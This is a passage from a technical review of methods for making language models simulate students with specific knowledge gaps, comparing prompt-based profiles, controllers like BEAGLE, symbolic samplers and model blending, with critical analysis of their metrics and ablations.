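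These results show that models tend to be right by default. This is slightly different from failing to follow a profile, since several of the prompts said little or nothing about what the pupil knew. In both studies, the model also continued a real conversation, so its own slips never became part of the history.

### Whether a misconception survives feedback

Raphael's profile forbids him to learn, but many simulations need a pupil who learns from good explanations and not from bad ones. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model received a mathematics problem and a wrong answer it was supposed to believe, then one of three kinds of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer. *Misaligned* feedback addressed a different but plausible misconception. *Generic* feedback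 said only that the answer was wrong and asked the pupil to try again.

A pupil with a real misconception should move to the correct answer mostly after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues call such a change a flip, and measure how selective a model is with the Selective Flip Score:

SFS = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

F is the share of cases in which the model flips after that kind of feedback. A perfectly selective pupil scores 1, and one that flips equally often whatever the teacher says scores 0.

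On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B flipped in 96% of cases after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, flipped in 73%, 68% and 59% of cases and scored 0.09. No model scored above 0.14 on either problem set, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback connected to its own approach.

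However, the prompts gave the model a wrong answer to defend without describing the misconception behind it, so this is not a direct test of whether a model follows a written profile. Do and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the model first explains its wrong answer in a sentence. The stronger models gave explanations that fitted the intended misconception, but after feedback they abandoned it just as readily as without the explanation.

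More capable models scored lower on the test by Do and colleagues but leaked less in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The difference in prompts may explain this. Raphael's profile includes how he subtracts and phrases for turning down a lesson, and a better model can follow such instructions more closely. The prompt used by Do and colleagues contains little to follow beyond the wrong answer, so greater ability mainly helps the model solve the problem.

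Models can also learn selectivity. Do and colleagues trained two small models on examples of pupils who changed their answers only after targeted feedback, which raised the models' scores by 0.09 to 0.56.

### The pull of knowledge and the pull to agree

A simulated pupil might give up a misconception because the model can produce the right answer, or because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. In the first case, a developer has to keep the solution out of the reply, while in the second they might only need to make the pupil more stubborn.

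Knowledge alone explains some leaks. The teacher who asked Raphael about the apples had expressed no opinion for him to agree with, and he still gave the correct answer. One of Do and colleagues' examples also suggests this. The problem was |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The pupil had answered 13. In the misaligned feedback, the teacher said not to split up the expression inside the bars, which has nothing to do with the error. The model replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can never be negative, a point the teacher had not made.

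Do and colleagues also sorted the replies by type. They call a flip sycophantic if the pupil changes to the right answer without engaging with the feedback, as in "Oh, you're right. The answer is 57." Sycophantic flips were rare, and far more often the pupil gave a plausible explanation for its new answer. Do and colleagues infer that the models were mostly solving the problem again from their own knowledge.

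That inference explains where the new answer came from, but not why the model dropped the old one. A model that gave in to the teacher and then solved the problem properly would not count as sycophantic by this definition. All three kinds of feedback also told the pupil that it was wrong, and for most of the models that statement alone produced a flip more than 90% of the time. Having the teacher insist on a *wrong* answer would separate the two explanations better, because a pupil using its knowledge would give the correct answer, while one that was simply agreeing would give the teacher's. On the present evidence, knowledge supplies the content of most leaks and can cause them without any pressure, but a teacher's correction often triggers them.

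The length of the conversation may also matter. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the instructions have less influence as the conversation grows. Length can't fully explain Raphael's behavior, since he broke his profile in 61.7% of replies to a single question. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with ADHD, found that their visible symptoms faded in long unscripted conversations but hardly at all in scripted ones. Their self-descriptions stayed stable throughout, so asking a simulated student about its profile is a poor way to check whether it is acting on that profile.

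One possible remedy is to separate deciding what the pupil has learned from playing the pupil. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) keeps a table that marks each skill as mastered, not mastered or subject to a particular misconception. After each message from the tutor, one call to the language model updates the table, and a second call uses it to write the pupil's reply. In 40 test cases, the relevant entry changed every time the feedback addressed the pupil's difficulty, and never when the tutor merely asked for another try, said something irrelevant, explained a different skill or gave away the answer. Although the update instructions listed most of these as reasons to leave the table unchanged, the model followed them reliably when its task was to judge the feedback instead of playing the pupil.

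The table also affected what the pupil could do. Ambati and colleagues removed the earlier conversation and gave the pupil new problems that needed the same skill. Its accuracy was 5% with the original table and 68% with the table as it was after relevant feedback.

An accurate table evidently did not stop the model from using skills that the pupil lacked according to the table. In a separate sample of 180 tutoring replies, a language-model judge found that only 61% were consistent with the table on every skill in question. That figure is rough, since human raters who labelled a smaller set of replies agreed with one another only 42% of the time.

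## Putting a controller around the model

AdaTutor relied only on the prompt to keep the model from using skills that its pupil lacked. With a controller, program code directs each step, and the model supplies only the words or code for that step.

BEAGLE, the simulated Python student that made up its own sine and cosine, works this way. An and colleagues group earlier simulators by whether they control the student through the prompt, the model's weights or word probabilities, or the surrounding architecture. They put BEAGLE in the architectural group and call it the closest precedent for their own system. That classification fits most of BEAGLE, but it uses a prompt instruction to take knowledge away from the student.

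### One step of a run

Suppose BEAGLE is simulating a weak student partway through the ramp exercise. A run ends when the student's program passes all 22 tests or after 30 steps. At each step, the controller first randomly chooses whether the student works, drifts off topic, or asks a tutor for help. In an off-topic step, the student's mind wanders and the code doesn't change. Wang and colleagues took the odds from records of real students. The chance of drifting off peaks about three quarters of the way through a session, at 9% per step for a weak student and 4% for a strong one. Strong students ask for help slightly more often than weak ones.

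If the student keeps working, the controller picks a phase and an activity. The four phases are planning, enacting (trying things out), monitoring and reflecting, and they come from research on how students regulate their own learning. The three activities are constructing code, debugging it and assessing the result.

A *semi-Markov process* chooses the next phase and draws the length of each phase from a separate distribution. In a plain Markov process, the next phase depends only on the current one and the chance of leaving is the same at every step, which ties the spread of phase lengths to their average. Weak students in the real data tended either to leave the enacting phase quickly or to get stuck in it, and the relative spread of their phase lengths was 42% greater than a Markov process allows. Those data are thin, covering only 227 stretches of work by nine students.

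Suppose the draw is enacting and debugging. The system then prepares the knowledge state for the prompt. BKT gives a mastery probability for each of the 14 skills in this exercise. The system labels each skill unknown (below 0.3), partial (0.3 to below 0.7) or mastered (0.7 or above) and puts the result into words.

Two separate calls to the language model follow. In the first, a *Strategist* writes a goal, a state of mind and a directive, such as to change the friction value and see whether the block slows down. It does this once per phase, so one directive can govern several steps. In the second, an *Executor* receives the directive and writes the student's code and a sentence or two of thinking aloud. Wang and colleagues separated the calls to keep the model from silently correcting planned errors.

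The phase and activity also determine what the Executor reads. When it debugs in the enacting phase, its instructions call for quick, superficial fixes. A filter withholds diagnostic feedback during this phase, so the Executor has to change the code without fully knowing what went wrong. Much of the struggle in a BEAGLE run therefore comes from instructions and missing feedback that are independent of the table of skills.

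The knowledge-state table changes only during the monitoring and reflecting phases, on the theory that students learn when they examine their work. In an experiment with 440 runs, strong students spent about 35% of their time in those two phases and weak students about 19%, so the strong students had almost twice as many chances to raise their mastery, even if both groups started with the same table.

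The first version of the paper gives two accounts of the evidence behind these updates. In one, a checker parses the student's code and credits every skill that the student applied correctly, even if the program as a whole fails. In the other, the system draws a right or wrong answer at random, using the probability that BKT predicts. If the answers are drawn this way, the Bayesian update leaves the mastery probability unchanged on average, and only the learning step raises it. An entry of 0.10 would then average 0.33 after one update and 0.79 after five, regardless of the code the student wrote. The student's behavior would match the table only if the model followed the prompt.

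### Blocking a skill

Wang and colleagues call the warning that blocks a skill *explicit flaw injection*. Both the Strategist and the Executor receive it. The warning also states that the student will be stuck and confused if the code needs the blocked concept, which can be the math library or something as basic as if/else statements.

Help from a tutor program lifts the block. When the student asks for help, the tutor receives a summary that names the skill with the lowest mastery. It gives its most explicit hints when that mastery is below 0.3, and the student applies the hint at the next step. The table entry can then change again, and one credited success is enough to move it from unknown to partial, which is fast for a student who is supposed to have never heard of the concept. The tutor also reads the same table that should govern the student, so it never has to infer from the student's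 code what is missing.

The block removes nothing from the model, so it works only if the model complies. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, measured compliance with a similar instruction. Thirteen models answered 60 short questions about Python programs while pretending to hold one of 30 documented misconceptions, such as that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and" (it stops if the first side is false). Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fitted the misconception 96.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did 85% of the time. All their other answers were correct.

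Qwen3-coder, a model trained especially on code, followed the misconception on 45% of the questions, while the general-purpose Qwen3 of the same size followed it on 86.7%. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-coder sometimes started from the misconception, then dropped it halfway and solved the question. Yeltekin attributes this to training on large amounts of correct code. Among the smallest Qwen models, though, the code-trained one followed misconceptions more often than its general-purpose counterpart, 53% against 38%.

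Complying was easier on these questions than it is in a BEAGLE exercise. Each question offered the misconception's answer as an option, and on the half that were true-or-false, any wrong answer fitted the misconception. A student in BEAGLE can lapse at any of up to 30 steps, and a lapse can affect later steps because the code carries over. A model with a high compliance rate on single questions may therefore still lapse in many runs. If it complied 96.7% of the time at each of 30 steps, and the steps were independent, only 37% of runs would be free of lapses. At 85%, fewer than 1% would be. These figures are only illustrative, because real lapses are unlikely to be independent and not every step gives the model an opportunity to use a blocked skill.

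A model can also follow such an instruction literally and still benefit from what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examines forecasts by models told to ignore everything after a certain date. Because a model's forecasts may reflect later facts even when its reasoning leaves them out, the study measures leakage by forecast accuracy rather than by what the models wrote.

BEAGLE's evidence that flaw injection works is a side-by-side comparison of code from the ramp exercise. Without the block, the agent converts the angle with the math library. With it, a strong student writes the two made-up formulas, and a weak student guesses values from the tests' expected outputs. Neither uses the library, so the block did constrain the model.

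But the comments in the strong student's code show knowledge that a real novice would be unlikely to have. One describes the sine formula as a "linear approximation, probably off for large angles", and the next calls the cosine formula wrong too. A novice who had invented these formulas in good faith would have no reason to doubt them. The first comment is also mistaken. Relative to the true sine, the formula is worst for small angles, where it is about 36% too low, and it is exact at 90 degrees. The warning would suit a different approximation that physics students learn, in which the sine of a small angle is roughly the angle in radians, so the model seems to have added an expert's caveat to the wrong formula.

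The first version of the paper included a similar comparison from an exercise about a boat crossing a current, where the blocked agent arrived at the same two formulas. This second example adds a little evidence, but a convincing test would count how often blocked skills appeared in the code over many runs. BEAGLE's checker could do much of the counting, since it already parses the code to identify which skills the student applied.

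The same checker could also enforce the block. Jiang and colleagues use a similar system, which checks each answer against the limits set for the learner and has the model write a new one if it breaks them. Checking for the math library would be easy, because a program has to import it by name. Converting degrees to radians is harder to detect, because a model can just multiply by 0.01745, and a checker may not recognise that number.

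### Fifty runs of thirty steps

Wang and colleagues ran each version of BEAGLE 50 times on Python physics exercises, with at most 30 steps per run, and tried six backbone language models. They compared it with a plain language model and several other simulators, including SimStudent and CoderAgent. SimStudent is an older program that follows fixed rules and repeats its errors mechanically. CoderAgent combines a language model with a theory of human cognition.

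| System | Runs solved | Recurring errors | Realism (1 to 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model | 100% | 7.8% | 1.18 |
| CoderAgent | 56% | 49.6% | 1.14 |
| SimStudent | 0% | 92.0% | 1.00 |
| BEAGLE on Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 86.2% | 2.44 |
| BEAGLE on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 81.5% | 2.68 |

The plain model usually finished in about six steps, while BEAGLE's runs averaged 26 to 29. This is a large change in behaviour, much larger than any prompt produced in the algebra experiment by An and colleagues. But a low solve rate is easy to produce. Hidden error messages, instructions to make superficial fixes and steps lost to daydreaming would make an expert fail more often too, and none of them depends on what the student knows. Wang and colleagues treat a solve rate of 100% as a sign of too much competence, but they don't say what rate would be right.

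Their main evidence that a student's gaps persist is the share of error types in a run, such as Python's NameError or a failed test, that occurred at least twice. They cite the competence paradox that Yuan and colleagues described as a reason for measuring this, because a real novice keeps running into the same trouble while a language model quickly fixes it.

Error recurrence is a loose measure of a gap in knowledge. An error that remains after one attempt to fix it can count as recurrent, and so can two unrelated mistakes of the same type, such as a misspelled variable and a missing import, which both raise a NameError in Python. Errors also have more chances to recur in a run of 29 steps than in one that ends after six. The error types don't correspond to the skills in BEAGLE's table either. A student who forgets to convert degrees to radians sees only a failed test, which could have many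 other causes.

Another language model read each run and rated its realism from 1 to 3. Its ratings agreed well with the joint verdict of two experts on 30 runs (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the rating instructions penalise some of the same faults that BEAGLE's prompts forbid. Both use the term "psychic debugging" for spotting an error before running the code. The realism score therefore partly measures whether the model followed BEAGLE's prompts.

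People also had trouble telling BEAGLE's code from real students' code. In a test, 71 participants made 852 judgments and were right 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. They saw only the code changes, not the student's think-aloud remarks, and a separate program had first split BEAGLE's large edits into typing-sized pieces. Some of the cues that gave BEAGLE away were signs of competence. For example, the simulated students sometimes imported the math library in advance, while real students imported it when they first needed it.

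One participant wondered whether a piece of code was bad because the person was bad at coding or because the AI was inconsistent. Realism is doubtful evidence that the model followed the table for the same reason, since a student can look equally real whether they fail for the reason given in the table or at random.

### Taking the controller apart

To find out which parts matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Gemini 2.0 Flash.

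| Version | Recurring errors | Realism (1 to 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 86.2% | 2.44 |
| Without BKT | 90.2% | 2.33 |
| Without the semi-Markov process | 83.2% | 2.38 |
| Without off-topic steps and requests for help | 91.0% | 2.54 |
| Without the Strategist's memory | 86.3% | 2.42 |
| Without the Executor's memory | 83.2% | 2.38 |
| Strategist and Executor merged | 65.3% | 1.88 |

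Merging the Strategist and the Executor is by far the most harmful change. When one call both plans the student's move and writes the code, the model goes back to correcting the errors it was supposed to make. An Executor that receives a finished directive has a narrower task, and it can follow instructions, as it was trained to do, and still produce a bad program. Separating the two roles is more promising than asking a model to forget something, and it resembles Jiang and colleagues' decision to let the model predict a mistake before writing it.

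Yet even the merged version has a recurrence rate of 65.3%, more than eight times that of the plain model. No single part in the table accounts for most of the increase. Wang and colleagues attribute the persistent errors to the split between Strategist and Executor and to the filter on error messages, but none of these versions removes the filter. The filter may cause much of the increase, because a model that can't see the diagnosis will repeat errors however much it knows. It would use that knowledge again once it could see the message.

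The semi-Markov process has little effect on either column, but a very large effect on how closely the mix of activities matches that of real students. Wang and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(real) log [P(real) / P(simulated)]

The sum runs over the three activities, and each P is the share of steps spent on one of them. The score is 0 when the shares are identical. The complete system scored 0.31, and removing the semi-Markov process raised the score to 6.81.

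A divergence of 6.81 means that one activity had almost disappeared from the simulation. The real students in the test data divided their steps almost evenly between constructing and debugging. If a simulation spent just one step in 1,500 on debugging and the rest on constructing, the divergence would still be below 3. So 6.81 probably reflects runs in which the model never debugged, and its exact size depends on how the calculation handles a zero.

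The complete system's good score is also less impressive than it seems, because the controller draws each activity from odds based on real students and the measure then counts those activities. Wang and colleagues reduce this circularity by comparing the result with records from other students. But the count shows only that the controller issued a realistic sequence of labels, since it doesn't assess the code written under a label such as "debugging".

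Removing BKT raised recurrence by only 4 points and lowered realism by only 0.11. With 50 runs that varied this much, both differences are well within the range of chance. Removing the daydreaming and the requests for help changed both figures by about as much. Wang and colleagues take the BKT result to mean that BKT affects how errors appear more than whether they persist, which may be true, but a difference this small doesn't establish it.

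The knowledge state may still have an effect that the ablations don't measure, because neither column refers to the table of skills. If BKT determined *which* skills a student failed at, removing it could destroy the match between student and profile while leaving the amount of repetition and the realism unchanged. Wang and colleagues test that match directly in a separate analysis, by correlating mastery with test results. The ablations do show that the rest of the controller produces BEAGLE's struggling, believable students without the knowledge state.

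Jiang and colleagues found the opposite when they ablated their own system. The learner's state was the main source of its gains, perhaps partly because that state is more specific than BEAGLE's. It can lead to a requirement that the answer contain one concrete error at a given step of the working. BEAGLE's table gives a word such as "partial" for each skill and leaves the model to decide what follows.

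The two teams also measured different things. Jiang and colleagues compared each simulated learner with a particular real one, so a wrong state would lower the score. Any persistent and believable struggle scores well on BEAGLE's measures, so a simulated student who was supposed to have trouble with friction but instead kept failing at trigonometry would score just as well.

### Strong and weak students on different backbones

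Each BEAGLE student has a high or low behavioural profile, which sets the probabilities in the semi-Markov process. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, strong students solved the exercise only 4 percentage points more often than weak ones. If the 50 runs were split evenly between strong and weak students, as the figures suggest, that is 3 successes out of 25 against 2. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the gap was 40 points, or 18 out of 25 against 8 on the same split. Wang and colleagues put the gap between the top and bottom quarters of real students at roughly 20 to 40 points, so the newer model comes much closer to the gap between real students.

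The weak students on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 32% of the time, while the strong students on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 12% of the time. The controller design and the starting values in the table were the same, so the reversal came from changing the backbone. A developer who tuned the profiles on one model and then upgraded to another would get students with different abilities.

The ablations used Gemini 2.0 Flash, on which even the complete system produced almost no difference between strong and weak students. This also limits what the ablations can show about skill levels. The first version of the paper nevertheless concluded that removing the knowledge constraints makes the difference collapse.

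Wang and colleagues still see signs of competence in the strongest of their six backbone models, as one would expect if the controller slows a model down without removing what it knows. Each step that isn't off-topic or blind gives the model another chance to write a working program, and a more capable model needs fewer chances.

In the experiment with 440 runs, half used the low behavioural profile and half the high one. Wang and colleagues independently varied whether the student sounded confused or strategic. Students with the low profile spent 42.5% of their time enacting, compared with 18.4% for the high profile, so the controller strongly affected how they worked. But the profile made no significant difference to how many solved the exercise. Students who kept returning to enacting failed more often, but this habit accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success (a correlation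 of −0.19). The way of talking made no difference either, with solve rates of 12.7% and 13.6%.

If gaps in the table were holding the students back, hints aimed at those gaps should have helped the most. Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of tutor and a condition without hints, with ten runs each. All the students were weak and asked for help at the same five steps. With the two tutors that used the mastery probabilities to choose hints, students solved the exercise in four and two runs. They solved it in five runs with a simple tutor that did not use the table, three with a rule-based tutor, and three without hints. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to rank the tutors, but the results give no evidence that hints on the skills marked as weakest made these students more successful.

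## Letting the symbolic state decide the answer

In BEAGLE, the language model still writes the student's program, so the model's own ability can affect the program at any step. An and colleagues prevented this for multiple-choice questions by having ordinary code use the profile to choose the answer, which the model only explains afterwards.

### From a textbook to a student

An and colleagues used a language model, with people checking its output, to break the ten chapters of an open algebra textbook into 864 short statements, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. One is that converting units uses the identity property of multiplication. Together the statements form the *curriculum knowledge graph*, and each works as a very small knowledge component. Of these, 461 are definitions, 302 are steps or other parts of a procedure, and 101 concern which method to use for a task.

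For each of the 379 SAT algebra questions, a model and human reviewers listed the statements a student needs to reach the correct answer. This list is the question's *chain*. If a solution needed a step that was missing from the graph, they recorded it as a gap, which the student also has to get right. They then built a *distractor map*, which links a failed step to the wrong option it would produce. Some steps have no entry because failing them leads to none of the options.

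The profile is a *stochastic student knowledge graph*, which gives each of the 864 statements a mastery probability and all gap steps one shared probability. An and colleagues drew these probabilities at random from a range they chose for each profile. The table shows the ranges and the resulting accuracy on the 377 questions. They also tested prompts on these questions, and no prompt lowered any profile's accuracy below 86.5%.

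| Profile | Mastery, chapters 1–2 | Mastery, chapters 3–10 | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-expert | 0.85–0.99 | 0.85–0.99 | 85.2% |
| Average | 0.50–0.70 | 0.50–0.70 | 57.8% |
| Struggling | 0.10–0.30 | 0.10–0.30 | 44.1% |
| Weak basics | 0.10–0.25 | 0.60–0.80 | 48.5% |
| Weak advanced topics | 0.80–0.95 | 0.15–0.35 | 59.9% |

### The sampler and the narrator

The system works in two stages:

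answer = S₁(chain, profile, seed)

explanation = S₂(answer, trace)

S₁ is the sampler, which makes no calls to a language model. The seed is a recorded number that makes the sampler's random draws repeatable, and the trace lists which steps succeeded or failed. S₂ is the language model. It receives the answer, the trace and the part of the profile that the question involves, and writes an explanation in the student's voice.

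For each step, the sampler first draws whether the student knows it, using the mastery probability p. If the student does know it, a second draw decides whether they slip, which happens 5% of the time. The chance that a step succeeds is therefore

P(success) = p × (1 − 0.05) = 0.95p

Each step gets a 1 if it succeeds and a 0 if it fails, and the sampler multiplies these together:

correct = success₁ × success₂ × … × successₖ

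A single failure makes the product 0, however well the student does on the other steps. This rule comes from DINA, a standard model in educational testing. An and colleagues relax it by leaving definitions out of the product, so a student who forgets the meaning of "variable" may sound hesitant in the explanation but can still get the answer right.

### The gasoline question

In one of the questions, Alan's car travels 25 miles on a gallon of gasoline, which costs $4, and he wants to spend $5 less on gasoline each week. The task is to choose the equation for m, the number of miles he should cut each week. Each mile costs 4/25 of a dollar, so the answer is option D, (4/25)m = 5. Option B, (25/4)m = 5, has the rate upside down. Option C, (4/25)m = 95, uses the wrong amount of money, and option A makes both errors.

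The chain contains the definition of a variable, two statements about converting units, and three about translating a sentence into an equation. It also contains a gap step, which combines the price per gallon and the miles per gallon into a price per mile.

Suppose the struggling student fails the unit conversion. The product is 0, and the distractor map links this failure to option B. The model then receives option B and the trace, and explains how the student inverted the rate. If the student had failed to translate the sentence instead, the map would have selected option C.

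With the definition left out, six steps count. At a mastery of 0.2, each succeeds 19% of the time, so the struggling student would get through all six about once in 21,000 attempts. Even the near-expert, at an average mastery of 0.92, would do so only 45% of the time. These rates are probably too low, because the sampler draws every step independently. Three of the six steps are part of translating the same sentence, and a real student who can do one of them can probably do the others.

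### Why the struggling student still scores 44.1%

If one missing step is enough to fail a question, a student with mastery of about 0.2 should get very few right. This one scores 44.1%, probably because of two design choices.

The first is guessing. The formula above gives no credit for guesses, and An and colleagues write that a failed step leads to one of the wrong options. But they say the simplest version of their sampler has a 25% chance of answering correctly after a failed step, and each later version builds on that one. The results suggest that the later versions kept this guess. When definitions still counted, the struggling student scored between 24% and 28%. Without guessing, the expected score would have been about 19% even if every question had only one step.

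The second is leaving out definitions, which make up more than half of the graph. If a question's chain contains only definitions, the student always answers it correctly, whatever their mastery. If guesses are right 25% of the time, a score of 44.1% means the struggling student passed every step that counted on about 25% of the questions and guessed correctly on another 19%.

The score of the student who is weak in advanced topics is clearer evidence that some questions have no steps that count. This student's mastery averages 0.25 on the later chapters, but they correctly answered 62.5% of the 96 questions that draw only on those chapters. Even with guessing, a score that high is likely only if about a third of those questions have no steps that count.

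These choices affect scores as much as the profile does. Leaving out definitions raised the scores of every profile except the near-expert by 16.6 to 19.5 percentage points, while the average and struggling students' scores are only 13.7 points apart. A developer could therefore get a struggling student to score 30% without changing any mastery probabilities.

### Where the errors fall

The profile also affects which questions the student misses. The College Board, which runs the SAT, sorts its algebra questions into five skills. For the two uneven profiles, An and colleagues compared the student's error rates on weaker and stronger skills. The student with weak basics missed questions on linear equations in one variable 21.7 percentage points more often than questions on the other skills. For the student with weak advanced topics, the gap was 7.9 percentage points. Both gaps are larger than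 any prompt produced, and larger than those from scattering the same number of errors at random.

The difference between the two profiles is easier to understand by chapter.

| Profile | Early chapters only | Both | Later chapters only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak basics | 39.3% | 39.9% | 75.0% |
| Weak advanced topics | 70.0% | 48.3% | 62.5% |

The student who was weak in advanced topics did worst on questions that mix early and later material, not on those that use later material alone. An and colleagues explain that mixed questions have longer solution chains, which give more chances to fail. An error can therefore reflect the length of a solution as well as a particular weakness.

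Average mastery also predicts the score poorly. The student with weak advanced topics scored highest, yet average mastery is about 0.40 for that student, 0.57 for the one with weak basics and 0.60 for the average student. About three quarters of the questions need something from the first two chapters, which the highest-scoring student knows well.

### What each mechanism adds

An and colleagues built the sampler in four versions, each adding one mechanism to the previous version, and ran them all with the same random draws. The first version made a single draw for each step and counted every step. Working back from the published changes gives first-version scores of about 81% for the near-expert and at most 30% for the struggling student, a gap of more than 50 points, compared with 41 in the finished system. The sampling alone therefore separates the students, and the later mechanisms narrow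 the gap.

The second version added slips, which lowered the near-expert's accuracy by 9.5 points and the other students' by at most 2.1, because students who know little have few chances to slip. The third left out definitions, which made the largest difference. The fourth added the distractor map, which could not change accuracy because it only affects which wrong option a student chooses.

In practice it rarely affected even that. Only 19 of the 1,895 records used a mapped wrong option, or about one wrong answer in forty. This is probably because the map applies only when the student knows a step but slips on it. At a mastery of 0.2, not knowing the unit conversion is 80 times as likely as slipping on it. If so, the map rarely sends a failed conversion to option B, and most wrong answers were random choices among the wrong options.

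It is also unclear whether the map reflects the mistakes real students make. An and colleagues derived it from the official solutions and the wrong options. *Take Out Your Calculators* shows that such mistakes are hard to predict without student data. The most common wrong answer among its simulated students matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model, which is not much better than chance. Those simulated students came from prompts, not a map, so the comparison is indirect.

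### Bypassing competence instead of limiting it

In all 1,895 records, which cover five profiles and 379 questions, the written explanation gave the answer the sampler had chosen, so the symbolic state completely controlled the outcome. This control doesn't depend on the backbone, because any model that copies the answer it receives will produce the same accuracies. BEAGLE's solve rates, by contrast, changed sharply with the model.

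But copying an answer is easy, and the perfect match doesn't show that the model has become less capable. The system bypasses the model's latent competence by making the decision elsewhere. That competence would be limited only if the model itself could no longer solve the problem, and the model that explains option B can presumably still solve the gasoline question. If a teacher asked the student what one mile costs, the sampler would have no answer ready, so the model would have to reply on its own, and its competence could leak in the usual way.

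Letting the symbolic state decide the answer is enough for producing thousands of answer sheets to try out a test. A simulated pupil that has to discuss its reasoning needs more, because its explanation must come from the same gap in knowledge as its answer.

Models often fail at this when they know only the answer they have to reach. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 math problems, each with a wrong answer, and asked it to write the work of a confident seventh-grader who reaches that answer by making a single mistake. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3, and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the model had to arrive at 4. It set up the right equation and found 10, then subtracted 6 without justification.

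Another model gave 23.8% of the 26,584 explanations the lowest realism score, which covers cases like this one and explanations with broken arithmetic. Ikram and colleagues then removed the final answer from each explanation and had a small model, trained to continue flawed work, finish the explanation. It reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of them. The small model probably caused some of these failures, since it recovered the answer from only 70.2% of the examples in its main test.

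A model's competence is easier to see when it has to continue flawed work without knowing the answer in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a student's incorrect work and told not to correct it, but it still ended with the correct answer 70.4% of the time.

An and colleagues give their model more help by identifying the failed step in the trace. But if most wrong options are random, the failed step often won't lead to the chosen option. The model might have to explain how a student who cannot convert units chose (4/25)m = 95, where the conversion is correct. After a lucky guess, it has to explain how a student who failed a step got the correct answer. An and colleagues checked that the answers matched, which doesn't show that the explanations make sense.

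Using the distractor map for every failure that has an entry might help, because models are better at explaining wrong answers that have a clear cause. Yeltekin and Bauer showed models a question about a Python program and the answer that a known misconception would produce. Six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI correctly described the misconception in 85% to 92% of cases.

The sampler also redraws a student's knowledge for every question, so a struggling student may know how to convert units in one question and not in the next. BKT, however, assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it at any given moment, and Yuan and colleagues require a simulated student to apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. Drawing each student's knowledge once for the whole test would make the student more consistent.

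### Beyond multiple choice

The sampler needs a short list of possible answers, but a program can still fix the outcome in some tasks that lack one. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented mathematical misconceptions into small programs that calculate both the wrong answer and the working that leads to it. One program treats √(a² + b²) as a + b, so it places someone who walks 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north 11 blocks from the start, instead of about 8.5. A sampler could draw the misconception and let the program calculate the working and the answer, with the same error every time.

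Language models are much less reliable at this. Nine open-weight models, asked to apply a misconception from its description, gave the program's answer only 32.3% of the time on average. Some of the misses were ordinary errors rather than leaks, since the same models solved only 65.7% of the problems when asked for the correct answer.

In a conversation, a program can choose what kind of move the speaker makes next, but not every word. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates users to test AI assistants. A language model reads the assistant's reply, and fixed rules choose the user's next move, such as correcting the assistant or adding a constraint. The model then puts that move into words. In one scenario, a parent has to settle on a tempting children's camp that breaks the constraints they stated earlier. A simulated user controlled only by a prompt relaxed the constraints first.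 One whose moves were fixed in advance named the right camp as the only option, then chose the wrong one anyway.

With the prompt alone, 3 of 40 conversations stayed faithful to their scenario, compared with 14 with moves fixed in advance and 35 with rules that responded to the assistant. A sampler for conversations would therefore have to choose each move in response to the other speaker, rather than settle everything at the start as An and colleagues do. It would still depend on a language model to interpret what the other speaker said.

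Leaving more of the choice to the model weakens the control. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a simulated customer's goals in an explicit list, but the language model decides when to add, change or remove one. On a set of retail conversations, the list raised a score for the customer's behaviour from 73.1 to 91.3 with the largest model tested. On another set, a mid-sized model scored slightly lower with the list (80.4) than without it (82.5).

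Whole programs are harder still, since there are countless ways to write one. *KASER* (Duan, Fernandez and Lan, 2026) trains a model to simulate students' code and does not fix the outcome beforehand. However, it also sorts the errors in real students' programs into a list. A sampler could draw an error from this list, have the model write a program that contains it, and use a second model to check the result. In a test of such a checker, its agreement with human annotators was 0.749, where 1 is perfect, not far below the 0.814 between the annotators themselves. This method would control only the chosen error and leave the rest of the program to the model. For example, a checker that looked only for BEAGLE's wrong sine formula would have missed the telltale comment beside it.

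All these extensions need more preparation, and An and colleagues already list manual effort as a limitation of their system. People had to review the chain and the distractor map for every question, so adding a new subject means repeating most of that work.

The main limitation of An and colleagues' study is that it had no data from real students. They designed the profiles by hand, so their results show that stronger profiles score higher and that profiles make more errors in their weaker areas, but not that a real student with the same gaps would score 44.1% or choose the same wrong options. Real answer sheets would also help settle how often students guess correctly and how much a forgotten definition matters, which An and colleagues had to decide themselves.

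## Changing the model to match a target level

With An and colleagues' sampler, the language model stays as capable as before but no longer makes the decision. Other developers change the model itself so that it has less latent competence that could override the state. They blend its output with a weaker model's, choose a weaker model, or retrain the original one on students' mistakes.

But a weaker model doesn't necessarily match a table of mastery probabilities. If the table gives 0.9 for if/else statements and 0.1 for trigonometry, a model that is mediocre at both matches neither entry. To match the table, a method has to lower one skill without changing the others.

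### Blending a strong model with a weak one

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, run a strong and a weak model side by side and blend their scores before each token:

z(p) = (1 − p) × z(weak) + p × z(strong)
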